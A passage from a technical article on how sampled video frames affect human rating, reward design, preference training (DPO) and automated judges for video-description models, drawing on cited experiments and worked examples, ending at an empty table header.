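If the outcome prompts the false memory, watching the clip again may not correct it, because the viewer sees the outcome again. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest hiding the outcome or stopping the video before it. They also found some evidence that longer gaps are harder to fill in. With nine frames missing instead of four, people were more likely to feel that one event had ended and another had begun, even when the ball flew on as expected. But the nine-frame gap lasted 0.36 seconds, and people in Strickland and Keil's experiments filled in gaps of about the same length, so the two studies do not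 establish how long a gap must be for raters to notice it reliably.

### Testing video models in the same way

In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted Strickland and Keil's experiment for video models. They selected 20 Charades videos in which the moment of contact or release was clear, such as a shoe leaving a foot. They made six variants of each video, with or without that moment and with causal, unrelated or scrambled footage.

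Each model received the three complete variants of ten videos and the three incomplete variants of the other ten, 60 clips in all. With each clip, it received the frame that showed the contact and had to say whether that frame had appeared in the video. The ten models scored between 50 and 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. With 60 clips, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so even the best score is not clearly better than guessing.

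Two models with similar accuracy made different kinds of error:

| Model | Said yes when the frame was present | Said yes when it was missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 37% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 67% | 58% |

Gemini correctly identified more of the frames that were present, but it also answered yes for two-thirds of those that were missing. Both models had a d′ of 0.51, so they were equally poor at distinguishing present frames from missing ones, and Gemini was more biased towards answering yes.

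These false claims do not show that models fill in events as people do. People more often report seeing a missing contact when the ending implies it. Gemini showed only part of this pattern, and Qwen made fewer false claims after a causal ending than after an unrelated one. Chakraborty and colleagues do not claim that either difference is statistically significant. Frame sampling could also have affected the scores. If the frames sampled from a complete clip missed the contact, "no" would accurately describe what the model received, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

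Ten people took the test on part of the dataset and scored 80 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues decline to compare this with the models' scores, because people can remember earlier clips while a model starts afresh with each one. They report the human result only to show that the task is solvable. The overall score also doesn't show how often people reported seeing a contact that was missing from the clip. If half of their clips were incomplete, as in the models' test, they could have reported anywhere from none to 40 per cent of the missing contacts.

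People did worse on another task in the benchmark, which asked them to choose which of four sequences of frames came just before or after a named action. The wrong options included the correct frames in reverse and frames from a neighbouring action. People chose correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models also scored poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30 per cent, but 74 per cent when the options were written descriptions. A rater can recognise every action in a clip and still make mistakes about exactly what came next.

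### Replays and slow motion

Raters need replays because a single viewing is not enough to catch every brief event. In *Moment-Video*, Liu and colleagues report that people who watched the complete videos got about one answer in six wrong, and one in three for video games. Slowing the video down can help with questions of fact. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which referees judged more accurately in slow motion whether a foul had occurred. The benefit was greatest at corner kicks, where several players may be pushing or holding each other at once.

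Slow motion can also make an action look more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the actions to be more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*, viewers of a crime video rated the time the gunman had to assess the situation at 55 out of 100 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion. When the researchers simulated juries from the viewers' answers, slow motion raised the number that unanimously found an intent to kill from 39 in 1,000 to 150 in 1,000.

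Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that telling viewers how much time had really passed did not remove the effect of slow motion. Letting them watch at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it in four further experiments with 2,737 people, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016).

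The evidence from football referees is mixed. Spitz and colleagues asked 88 elite referees to judge 60 tackles, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. The referees matched an expert panel's decisions about equally often, 61 per cent at normal speed and 63 per cent in slow motion. But in slow motion the odds of a more severe decision, such as a red card instead of a yellow, were about two and a half times as high.

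Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found no such general bias among 80 elite English officials, who judged 56 per cent of incidents deliberate at normal speed and 54 per cent in slow motion. Slow motion made the officials more lenient about incidents that had earned a yellow card and tended to make them harsher about those that had earned a red. Spitz and colleagues showed the same footage once, either at normal speed or in slow motion, whereas Mather and Breivik showed each incident twice, and their slow-motion clips included less of the play before and after the contact.

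Slow motion can change people's judgement of intent without making it more accurate, though it does not always make them see more intent. The football rules that Mather and Breivik quote reserve slow motion for facts such as the point of contact and require normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence. Raters of video descriptions can likewise use slow motion to check whether the paw touched the cup, but they should judge "the cat deliberately pushed the cup" at normal speed.

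Long stretches of slow motion may also distort later judgements of speed. Mather and Breivik cite experiments in which normal action appeared up to 30 per cent faster after people had watched slow motion for a while. A rater who has just watched several minutes of slow replays may be too ready to accept that someone "ran" or that they "slammed" a door.

### Viewing rules for raters

The participants in these experiments were not rating descriptions written by models, so the following rules apply the findings to a new task.

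1. *Judge the sampled frames before watching the clip, if the project needs both judgements.* This order avoids hindsight from the clip, but the stills can prompt filling-in too, because a later one may show the outcome. The rater should therefore view them one at a time and note what each shows before judging what the whole set supports.

2. *Watch the clip at normal speed, and judge intent, force and speed from that viewing.* Slow motion can change these judgements, and seeing both speeds may not fully correct them.

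3. *Step through the frames for any claim about contact.* The rater should start before the supposed contact and look for a frame that shows it. By this point, the rater usually knows the outcome, which could prompt a false memory. For important claims, a second rater who has not seen the rest of the clip can check a version that stops before the outcome.

4. *Record the time of the frame that shows the contact.* A false memory can feel as certain as a real one, but it has no frame to point to, and a recorded time lets someone else check. At 30 frames per second, the cat's 0.3-second push takes up about nine frames, so a rater should have no trouble finding one if the paw is in view. If no frame shows the contact, the rater should record it as inferred and consider what else could have caused the outcome. The claim may still be true.

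5. *Include test clips with the key moment removed.* Expertise and warnings did not prevent false reports in the experiments, so a project cannot assume that its raters are immune. Test clips show how often they report something that was not there.

The test set should also include complete clips. Otherwise, a rater who always answers "not seen" would get a perfect score. Suppose a rater reports the contact in 18 of 20 complete clips and 12 of 20 incomplete ones. This rater usually reports contact when it is shown, but also reports it so often when it isn't that each report should be backed by a frame. Adding incomplete clips with unrelated endings would help show why. If the rater reports contact far less often in those, the outcome is probably prompting the false reports. If the rate stays about the same, the rater may be too ready to say yes.

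Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that marking up a suitable video takes 5 to 10 minutes, after which their software can produce the variants. Marking up 20 videos would therefore take about two to three and a half hours. Finding the videos takes longer, because each needs a clear contact, a visible result and some unrelated footage from the same scene. It also helps if the video already cuts between shots near the contact, because in a continuous shot the picture jumps where frames are missing, and raters who notice may realise they are looking at a test clip.

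## Turning judgements into training labels and rewards

Training on raters' marks makes highly rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Whether raters judged descriptions against the full clip or only the sampled frames therefore affects what the model learns to write about moments missing from those frames.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs λ points, and leaving the claim out earns 0. If raters will mark a claim true with probability p, asserting it earns this much on average:

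p − λ(1 − p)

Asserting the claim is better than silence when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.75 when λ = 3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of language models, but starts from the threshold. The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence is above t, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 3 points when t is 0.75.

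In the earlier example, the cat pushed the cup in 80 per cent of the clips that would produce the same six frames. The table shows the average reward for writing "The cat pushed it".

| Standard | Chance of a "true" mark | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 3 | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | To assert it |
| Frames, strict | 0 | −1 | −3 | To leave it out |
| Frames, lenient | 1 | 1 | 1 | To assert it |

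Labels based on the clip reward a well-founded guess. With λ = 5 the threshold would be 0.83, above the guess's 80 per cent chance of being right, so the model would learn to leave the claim out. That 80 per cent comes from the training videos, and a model that learned the guess from home videos of cats may repeat it for earthquake footage, where it is much less likely to be right.

Strict labels based on the frames teach the model to write descriptions like "the cup fell while the cat stood beside it". These are safer, but they leave out a likely cause that many readers would want to know.

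The scoring rule also has to cover hedged claims such as "the cat probably pushed it". If a hedged claim earns a full point when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, the model will hedge everything. One workable scheme sets λ = 3 for flat claims, gives a hedged claim half a point if the event happened, and deducts half a point if it did not. Hedging then scores better on average than saying nothing when p, the probability that the event happened, is above 0.5, and a flat claim scores better than hedging when p is above 0.83. At p = 0.8, a flat claim earns an average of 0.2 points and a hedged one 0.3, so the model learns to write "probably".

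These thresholds assume that the reward is the sum of the points for each claim. If the reward is instead the share of claims that are correct, the threshold depends on the rest of the description. For example, if eight of a description's ten claims are correct, adding an eleventh raises the expected share only if its chance of being correct is above 0.8.

Raters' mistakes also change the threshold. If raters wrongly accept 30 per cent of false claims, perhaps because they remember a contact that never happened, the threshold for λ = 3 drops from 0.75 to 0.64. The model then learns to guess more often than intended.

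No single value of λ suits every user. Someone who wants a lively summary of a holiday video may welcome guesses that an accident investigator would not. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this objection to fixed rewards for language models. The alternative is to state the required confidence in the prompt and vary the penalty to match. One earlier method of this kind failed to learn different behaviour for different targets, but the paper reports that its own method, RLEC, can adapt to the target.

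### Learning from a teacher who saw more

Before using rewards, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The person who wrote an example for a video model may have watched the whole clip. According to a well-known argument, such examples can teach the model to make things up.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument about language models in a 2023 talk, "Reinforcement learning from human feedback: Progress and challenges", which *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) cites. According to a summary by The Decoder, Schulman compared the knowledge a model gains in its initial training to a graph of facts, and said fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use that graph. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example with that answer teaches it to report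 what it knows. If it has never encountered the title of the film about Han Solo, an example with the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing.

The opposite mistake is to write an "I don't know" example for a question the model can answer, which teaches it to withhold the answer. The people who write the examples cannot see which questions the model can answer, so they cannot reliably avoid either mistake. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates a larger one's answers.

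Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains at greater length why rewards should help. The model produces its own answers, and invented ones will usually be wrong and score badly, so in the long run it scores better by relying on what it has already learned or declining to answer. In the comments, one reader objected that supervised fine-tuning had led to fewer hallucinations than reinforcement learning in results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Another replied that this held only for the largest version. A third objected that if training updates the whole network, the model may learn the missing fact.

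Later experiments partly support Schulman. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) found that small models trained on larger models' answers gave more wrong answers to new questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models were slow to learn examples containing new facts, and that their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned these examples.

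But the main reason may be that new facts interfere with stored ones, rather than a habit of guessing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they then taught it a million invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", its accuracy fell by 39 points. When the places had random codes for names, it never fell by more than 4 points. A habit of guessing should have developed in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls mainly because new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

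Their experiment counts an error as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered that question correctly. It therefore shows how models lose knowledge, but provides less evidence about what they do when they never had the answer. Schulman's argument is mainly about the second case, so both explanations could be right.

None of these experiments used video. Goldberg applies the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory, and considers supervised training effective when the answer is in the text supplied. Describing a video looks like the second kind of task. But if the writer saw the cat push the cup and the model's frames don't show it, the model wasn't given the answer, and the example has the same flaw as the one about "Solo".

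The problem is worse with frames because memorising what happened in one clip does not help a model describe the next, whereas a language model can reuse a memorised film title. Only the practice of filling gaps carries over to new clips. However, the problem is also easier to fix with frames. Nobody can list everything a model knows, but a developer with a frame log can check which frames the model received and remove claims they do not support from the examples.

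Imitation also handles uncertainty badly. In the six-frame example, suppose that a ball is responsible whenever the cat is not, and that every training example names the cause. A model that imitates the examples perfectly will name the cat 80 per cent of the time and the ball 20 per cent, regardless of which was the cause in a given clip. It will be wrong 32 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it always named the cat.

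### What a preference pair teaches

Many projects ask which of two outputs is better instead of scoring each one. They can train a reward model on the answers, or use them directly through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, derive it as follows:

1. The model should earn a high reward but stay close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. A number β sets how strongly departures from the reference count against it.
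2. For the model that best meets this goal, the reward for output y given input x is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the output, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and Z depends only on the input.
3. The chance that a rater prefers one output to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
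4. Both outputs have the same input, so the Z terms cancel.

If y_w is the preferred output and y_l the rejected one, training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The cat clip could have two captions, A, "The cat pushed the cup off the table", and B, "The cup fell while the cat stood beside it". A rater who has watched the clip prefers A, because it is true and more informative. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of B by 3, then with β = 0.1, the value Huang and colleagues used, the difference is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

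The input x contains the request and the six frames, so training has made "pushed" more likely for those frames, even when they come from the clip in which a ball hit the cup. A rater who watches that clip will prefer B, and training on that pair will make B more likely. If A wins 80 per cent of such pairs, the loss is lowest when σ of the difference equals 0.8. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of A over B by 4 to the power of 10, or about a million. Real training runs usually stop well short of this, but the model still learns to assert whichever account wins most often.

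In this example, training favours caption A only if it is true more than 50 per cent of the time, the same threshold as with λ = 1, because a pair does not record how much worse the losing caption was. The Decoder reports that Schulman saw the same weakness in the ranking-based reward model that OpenAI used at the time. A developer who considers a false claim three times as bad as a missed detail could give triple weight to the pairs in which A is false, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. A strict rater working from the frames would prefer B for both clips, and the model would learn to leave the push out.

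DPO can also lower the loss without making the preferred caption more likely. If the log-probability of the preferred caption A falls by 2 and that of B falls by 7, the difference between them still grows by 5. *LEANPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected outputs fell during training, and fell more sharply in a video model than in a text model. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which no rater has compared. Developers should check what the model writes after training as well as whether it ranks the pairs correctly.

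### How video projects build their pairs

Recent methods often build pairs automatically instead of asking people to compare captions. Besides *VistaDPO* and *LEANPO*, examples include *AVC-DPO* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), *SynPO* (Dang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Extra information behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|
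| *AVC-DPO* | Caption written after an instruction to attend to time or space | Caption written after a plain request | Scores from a larger model |
| *SynPO* | Highest-scoring of several captions | Lowest-scoring caption | Captions of short sections of the same video |
| *LEANPO* | Answer written with the correct answer as a hint | Answer written from an altered video, without the hint | The dataset's correct answer |
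| *VistaDPO* | Correct answer | Two wrong answers, one related to the video and one not | People's notes of times, key frames and object positions |
| *PaMi-VDPO* | Original video with a given answer | Altered video with the same answer | None |

In *AVC-DPO*, the model received two frames per second, up to 32 in all, so the interval between frames widens in videos longer than 16 seconds. Tang and colleagues do not say how many frames the larger model received when it scored the captions, so it is unclear whether it had more evidence. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The trained models scored higher on a captioning benchmark, but one of them wrote captions averaging about 680 tokens, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs rewarded detail without regard to length. They highlight as an improvement that the trained model wrote "late morning or early afternoon"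 where the original model had mentioned only bright sunlight. The time of day may well be right, but it is an inference, and training on pairs that favour detail encourages more such inferences.

The labelling step in *SynPO* uses more detail than the captioner has. Dang and colleagues split each video into short sections, have the model caption each one, and ask a language model whether the caption of the full video agrees. If a section's caption mentions a push that was missing from the frames used for the full-video caption, a full-video caption that guessed the push can score higher than one that left it out. The score also rewards captions that agree with others by the same model, which penalises unusual errors but favours a guess that the model makes every time.

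*LEANPO* comes closest to the situation Schulman described. The model writes its preferred answer after reading the correct one as a hint, then trains to give that answer without the hint. The hint can direct the model to evidence it overlooked in the frames, but if the frames don't contain the evidence, the training rewards a guess. Wang and colleagues report large gains on video questions, but accuracy alone cannot separate these two effects.

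The choice of preference pairs can matter as much as the training method. Huang and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to Video-LLaVA, an older model, with two sets of pairs. The earlier set, Hound-DPO, raised the model's accuracy on questions about hallucinated content from 20.3 to 43.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on basic questions from 95.1 to 83.4 per cent. The *VistaDPO* pairs raised the first score to 50.8 per cent and left the second almost unchanged at 95.4. The sets differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show which kind of labeller is better. The *VistaDPO* annotations also include the times of key frames. A developer could compare these times with a log of the sampled frames to find pairs whose deciding moment the model never received.

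*PaMi-VDPO* keeps the answer fixed and changes the video. It trains the model to give the answer a higher probability with the original video than with a version that has been cropped, reversed, shuffled or sampled at a different rate. This fails when the altered version still supports the answer, as when the clip is reversed but the answer is about the colour of a cup. Ding and colleagues trained one model on shuffled clips with questions about time and another on shuffled clips with mixed questions. The first hallucinated less and kept its general ability, while the second became worse at general tasks.

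The same idea could teach a model to make a claim only when it has the evidence. The answer "the cat pushed the cup" would be paired with two inputs. The preferred input would be a set of frames that includes the push, and the rejected input would be the six frames that miss it. Ding and colleagues did not test this use, which would need a frame log and a person to confirm that the six frames leave the push in doubt.

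### Using more frames to supervise fewer

A model can also supervise itself from a fuller view of the same video. He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Frame Differential On-Policy Self-Distillation for Video Reasoning*, wanted the benefit of extra frames without the cost of generating every practice answer from them. Their method works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question from 8 frames, and a program rewards them, mainly for being correct.
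2. The same model reads each answer again with 32 frames and calculates how probable each token would have been with this fuller view.
3. Training moves the 8-frame probabilities towards the 32-frame ones. Tokens that gained more than the answer's average count fully. Those that gained less count at 30 per cent, and only if the fuller view was confident.
4. Answers whose total reward was zero or negative are left out of this comparison.

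He and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model on six benchmarks with 16 frames per video. It averaged 58.2 per cent, compared with 57.2 after ordinary reward training from 8 frames and 57.6 when the model wrote its practice answers from 32 frames. But giving the comparison ten times as much weight reduced the average to 33.2 per cent.

On 500 test questions, the model was 48.6 per cent accurate with up to 16 frames and 42.8 per cent accurate with four evenly spaced frames. But on 8.0 per cent of the questions, it answered correctly with a sparser view and wrongly with the fuller one. He and colleagues take this as a reason not to treat the fuller view as an infallible teacher. The extra frames may have distracted the model, but some of the correct answers from sparser views were probably lucky guesses.

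This training is much like using labels from the clip. In the 12-second cat video, 32 evenly spaced frames have an 80 per cent chance of including the push, while 8 frames have a 20 per cent chance. When only the larger set includes it, the training makes "pushed" more probable for a model whose frames do not show it. Extra frames affected words for actions more than any other kind of word He and colleagues measured. Their tests measured accuracy, so they do not show how much of the gain came from reading the frames better and how much from guessing better.

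He et al. used a model as the teacher. Neither their study nor the five preference methods compare human raters who watch the clip with raters who see only the sampled frames. A direct test would have both groups label the same outputs, train one copy of a model on each group's labels, and score each copy separately on claims whose evidence appeared in the frames and claims whose evidence did not.

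### When raters disagree

Suppose five people judge whether "she opened the door" accurately describes a clip in which the door stops slightly ajar. Three accept the claim and two reject it. The table shows three ways to turn their votes into a reward.

| Method | Label | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | True | 1 | 1 |
| Vote share | 0.6 true | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Separate mark | Indeterminate | 0 | 0 |

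A majority vote gives a claim that most of five raters accepted the same label as one that all five accepted. This works best when the minority made independent mistakes. If each rater is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time. But raters can share a mistake. If each has a 60 per cent chance of remembering a contact that the clip left out, the majority of five will report it 68 per cent of the time, more often than a single rater would.

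Vote shares, often called soft labels, preserve disagreement between raters. With λ = 3, the model learns to make a claim only when more than three-quarters of raters would accept it. DPO can also use shares, by weighting each order of preference by its share of the votes. *LEANPO* does something similar, giving a small weight to the reverse preference in some pairs to allow for noise. But a share of 0.6 could mean that raters disagreed about the word "opened", could not see the door properly or were not paying attention.

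A separate "indeterminate" mark can record the reason. A claim with this mark should not always receive zero reward, because the model could then pad its descriptions with undecidable claims without lowering its reward. A small penalty would discourage this. Alternatively, the project could pair the claim with a more careful version, such as "she opened the door a crack", and mark that version as preferred.

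Some projects discard disputed examples. For *VistaDPO*, two trained annotators worked on each video independently, and the team dropped the samples on which the two disagreed. This removes careless errors but also borderline cases, so the model is not trained on claims that people find hard to judge.

Several checks can help to separate real ambiguity from carelessness:

- *Repeat some claims after a few days.* A careless rater will often give a different answer the second time. When the wording is ambiguous, raters are more likely to stand by their own answers and keep disagreeing with each other.
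- *Include claims with an obvious answer.* Someone who gets these wrong is probably not watching closely.
- *Look at where the minority votes fall.* If most come from one person, the problem is probably that rater. If they come from everyone but cluster on claims about half-open doors, the instructions need a convention.
- *Let the raters see the times and reasons that the others recorded.* Someone who missed the paw will usually change their mind on seeing the frame. Someone who thinks a crack is not "open" will not.

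The last check should come after the project has saved the original votes, because people may also give way to a confident colleague.

### Teaching a model to decline

A direct question such as "Did the cat touch the cup?" needs a reply even if the frames do not show enough to answer it. In that case, the best reply is usually to say that the frames are insufficient.

Rewards alone cannot teach a model to decline if it never does so, because there is then nothing to reward. Goldberg suggests training first on supervised examples of "I don't know" and then using rewards that give a correct answer a high score, declining a low score and a mistake a strongly negative score. He warns that the model may learn to decline too often, and that supervised examples alone tend to teach it to avoid certain topics. For example, a video model could learn to refuse every question about touching if all its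 unanswerable examples were about touching.

To prevent this, a developer could use each question twice, once with the frames that show the event and once with those frames removed. The wording would be the same, so the model would have to use the frames to decide whether to answer. Someone would need to check that the remaining frames don't reveal the answer, because otherwise the model would learn to decline questions it has the evidence to answer.

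Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. Whether its score rises or falls overall depends on λ, the number of points deducted for each mistake. Consider an invented test with 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. After training, the model declines 60 more unanswerable questions, which it previously got wrong, and 90 more answerable ones, 63 of which it previously got right. It therefore avoids 87 mistakes but loses 63 correct answers. Its score rises by 24 points if λ = 1 and by 198 if λ = 3, but falls by 19.5 if λ = 0.5.

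The result also depends on the mix of questions. With the same refusal rates but only 10 unanswerable questions among 1,000, the model would avoid about 36 mistakes and lose about 69 correct answers, a net loss at λ = 1. A single accuracy figure does not show this, so developers should report separate refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. The video methods above are designed to make models choose better answers, not to teach them to decline, so their results do not show how large either rate would be in practice.

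## Using automated judges that also see sampled frames

Human raters are too slow to check every output of a training run, so developers often use another model as an automated judge. The judge may not receive the video at all, or it may receive different frames than the model that wrote the description did. Its scores can therefore be wrong even when it reasons well from the evidence it has.

| Arrangement | What the judge receives | Typical error |
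|---|---|---|
| Text-only judge | A reference text, usually written from the full clip | Rejects true details that the reference leaves out |
| Video judge, same frames as the model | The model's own frames | Accepts false claims about moments between frames |
| Video judge, other frames | Frames from its own sampling | Rejects true claims about moments that only the model received |
| Trained reward model | Frames from its own sampling, after training on labelled pairs | Makes the same sampling errors and may favour guesses that were usually right in training |

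### Comparing a description with a reference

Early automatic scores counted the words that a description shared with a reference caption. According to *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), these scores agree only weakly with people's judgements, and researchers increasingly use language models instead. A language model can treat "the mug broke" and "the cup shattered" as equivalent, but it still checks the description only against the reference.

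Suppose the reference for the cat clip is "A cat stands by a cup, which falls off the table and breaks." Its writer saw the push but did not mention it. If a model writes "the cat pushed the cup", a text-only judge finds no support for this in the reference and may mark it as a hallucination. *Describe Anything* (2025) reports similar errors. Its model described changes in a person's gestures and expression that the reference had left out, and a GPT judge without the video counted them as hallucinations. Such scoring discourages detailed descriptions.

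*Frames2LoRA* (2026) uses a more lenient prompt. The judge penalises missing facts and direct contradictions, where the description and the reference cannot both be true, and lists other extra details separately. It would not penalise "the cat pushed the cup", but it would not penalise "a ball knocked the cup over" either, because the reference gives no cause for the fall. The list of extra details still shows a person which claims to check against the clip.

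Text-only judges do better when the reference answers the exact question asked, as in *Moment-Video*, where the judge seldom accepted an answer that people rejected.

The reference can also come from a model. In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave text-only judges detailed descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B in place of the videos. On questions about long videos, the best text-only judge rated the correct answer above a wrong one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best judge that received frames. The gap is small, but a text-only judge has no access to details the describing model missed.

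### Giving the judge frames

A judge that sees the same six frames as the model can assess whether those frames support a claim, so it suits the frame standard. It cannot reliably apply the clip standard, because the clips with the cat and the ball give it identical frames. If a description says "the cat never touched the cup", the judge has no evidence against it.

A judge that sees different frames from the model can contradict a correct claim. Suppose one of the model's frames, at 6.3 s, shows the paw on the cup, while the judge receives a frame every 2 seconds, starting at 0 s. If the model reports the push, the judge may call it a hallucination, because its own frames show only the moments before and after. At that spacing, a judge whose frames are sampled independently of the model's has an 85 per cent chance of missing the push.

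In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) studied the causes of such errors in collections of about 100 hours of video. They examined 100 comparisons that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61 per cent, the search software did not find the right stretch of video. In another 15 per cent, it found the right stretch, but no sampled frame showed the deciding moment. Faulty reasoning caused about 16 per cent of the errors, and misread images caused 6 per cent. Search failures would matter much less for a single short clip.

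A judge can seem to have overlooked an event that its sampled frames didn't show. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which GPT-5.2 preferred the wrong answer and their own two judges chose correctly. They attribute GPT-5.2's error to overlooking an important event. But GPT-5.2 received at most 16 frames and their judges up to 180, so GPT-5.2's frames may not have shown the event.

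Asking a judge several times does not recover a moment missing from its frames. In *Is Your World Simulator a Good Story Presenter?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) had automated judges use key frames to decide whether generated videos showed the events in a short story. They counted an event as complete only if all of a judge's verdicts agreed (GPT-4o gave three). This reduced the judges' tendency to be too generous, but the repeated verdicts were still based on the same frames. They also removed prompts on which GPT-4o agreed poorly with people, including some with fast movements or subtle changes, so the agreement they report is weak evidence of how well the judges assess brief events.

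### Training a reward model

Wei and colleagues built the reward model VideoDRM from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a single score, then trained the model with a loss of the same form as DPO's on the difference between the scores of the better and worse answers. VideoDRM receives 2 frames per second, up to 180 frames, so the frames are further apart in videos longer than 90 seconds.

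The reward model's training data includes 35,000 pairs of answers about videos. Models answered questions with known answers, and software paired right answers with wrong ones. No human rater compared the pairs. If a model correctly guessed what happened between sampled frames, its guess could therefore become the preferred answer. Another video model checked that the reasoning supported each answer, but that model could have missed the same moment. A reward model trained this way may learn which guesses are usually right, and then reward other models for making them.

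### How well judges agree with people

In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on 1,563 pairs of answers. The table compares their benchmark with three others. In each, the judge has to pick the better of two answers.

| Benchmark | Judge's frames | Best accuracy | Source of the correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAutoArena, as used by Waheed and colleagues | 1 per second, up to 180 | 90.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | People's preferences |
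| *VideoRewardBench*, by Zhang and colleagues | 8 to 128, or 1 per second for Gemini | 63.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | People's preferences or known answers, depending on the task |
| VURB, by Wei and colleagues | At most 12 to 240, depending on the judge | 63.8%, VideoDRM | Known answers, with human checks of the reasoning |
| *PlaylistEval*, by Islam and Song | 128 | 75.4%, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Errors inserted on purpose; people agreed with 93.0% of 152 choices |

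The scores are not always comparable within a benchmark, let alone across benchmarks. Wei and colleagues asked most judges to compare each pair eight times, and counted a success only if the judge chose the better answer more than four times. A judge that guessed at random each time would succeed on 36 per cent of pairs. VideoDRM scores each answer separately, so guessing would give it 50 per cent. VideoDRM's narrow lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 62.9 per cent, therefore does not show that it is the better judge.

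*VideoRewardBench* comes closest to measuring how well judges detect temporal errors. It has 413 pairs of short answers to questions about perception over time and hallucinated content. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 55.9 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 48.4 per cent. These are old models, and Zhang and colleagues made the set unusually hard by removing questions that a small Qwen model could answer. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust a judge on temporal claims without testing it first.

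More frames help some judges. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of frames from 1 to 64, the overall accuracy of LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained as a judge, rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, while several other judges gained little. Waheed and colleagues found that improvements levelled off at a cap of about 120 frames. But they sampled 1 frame per second, so raising the cap beyond 120 affected only videos longer than two minutes. Their result does not show that 120 frames are enough to catch brief events.

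A judge can also score well without the deciding frames. In one condition, Islam and Song spread the 128 frames evenly over about 100 hours, or one every 47 minutes. The evidence for each question lasted only 2 to 15 minutes in total, so the frames would usually have missed it. Gemini 3.7 Flash still chose correctly 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent when search software picked the frames. The audio and similar scenes elsewhere in the collection may have helped, and the wording of the answers probably did too. Islam and Song had rejected a set of answers only if two language models both ranked it correctly from the text alone, so weaker clues could have remained.

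An automated judge that agrees well with people on one kind of video may not do so on another. VideoJudge-7B, the larger of two judges that Waheed and colleagues trained, matched people's preferences up to 87.5 per cent of the time on VideoAutoArena but scored 47.8 per cent on PlaylistEval, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

### Changing only the judge's frame rate

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LabInstruct*, tested how much a judge's frame rate affects its scores. Eight video generators produced clips of laboratory procedures for 204 tasks. Most clips were about 4 or 12 seconds long. The judge marked each item on a clip's checklist, which averaged 16 items, as yes, no or unjudgeable. Fu and colleagues then scored the same clips at three frame rates with two judges.

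| Judge and generator | 2 per second | 4 per second | 8 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
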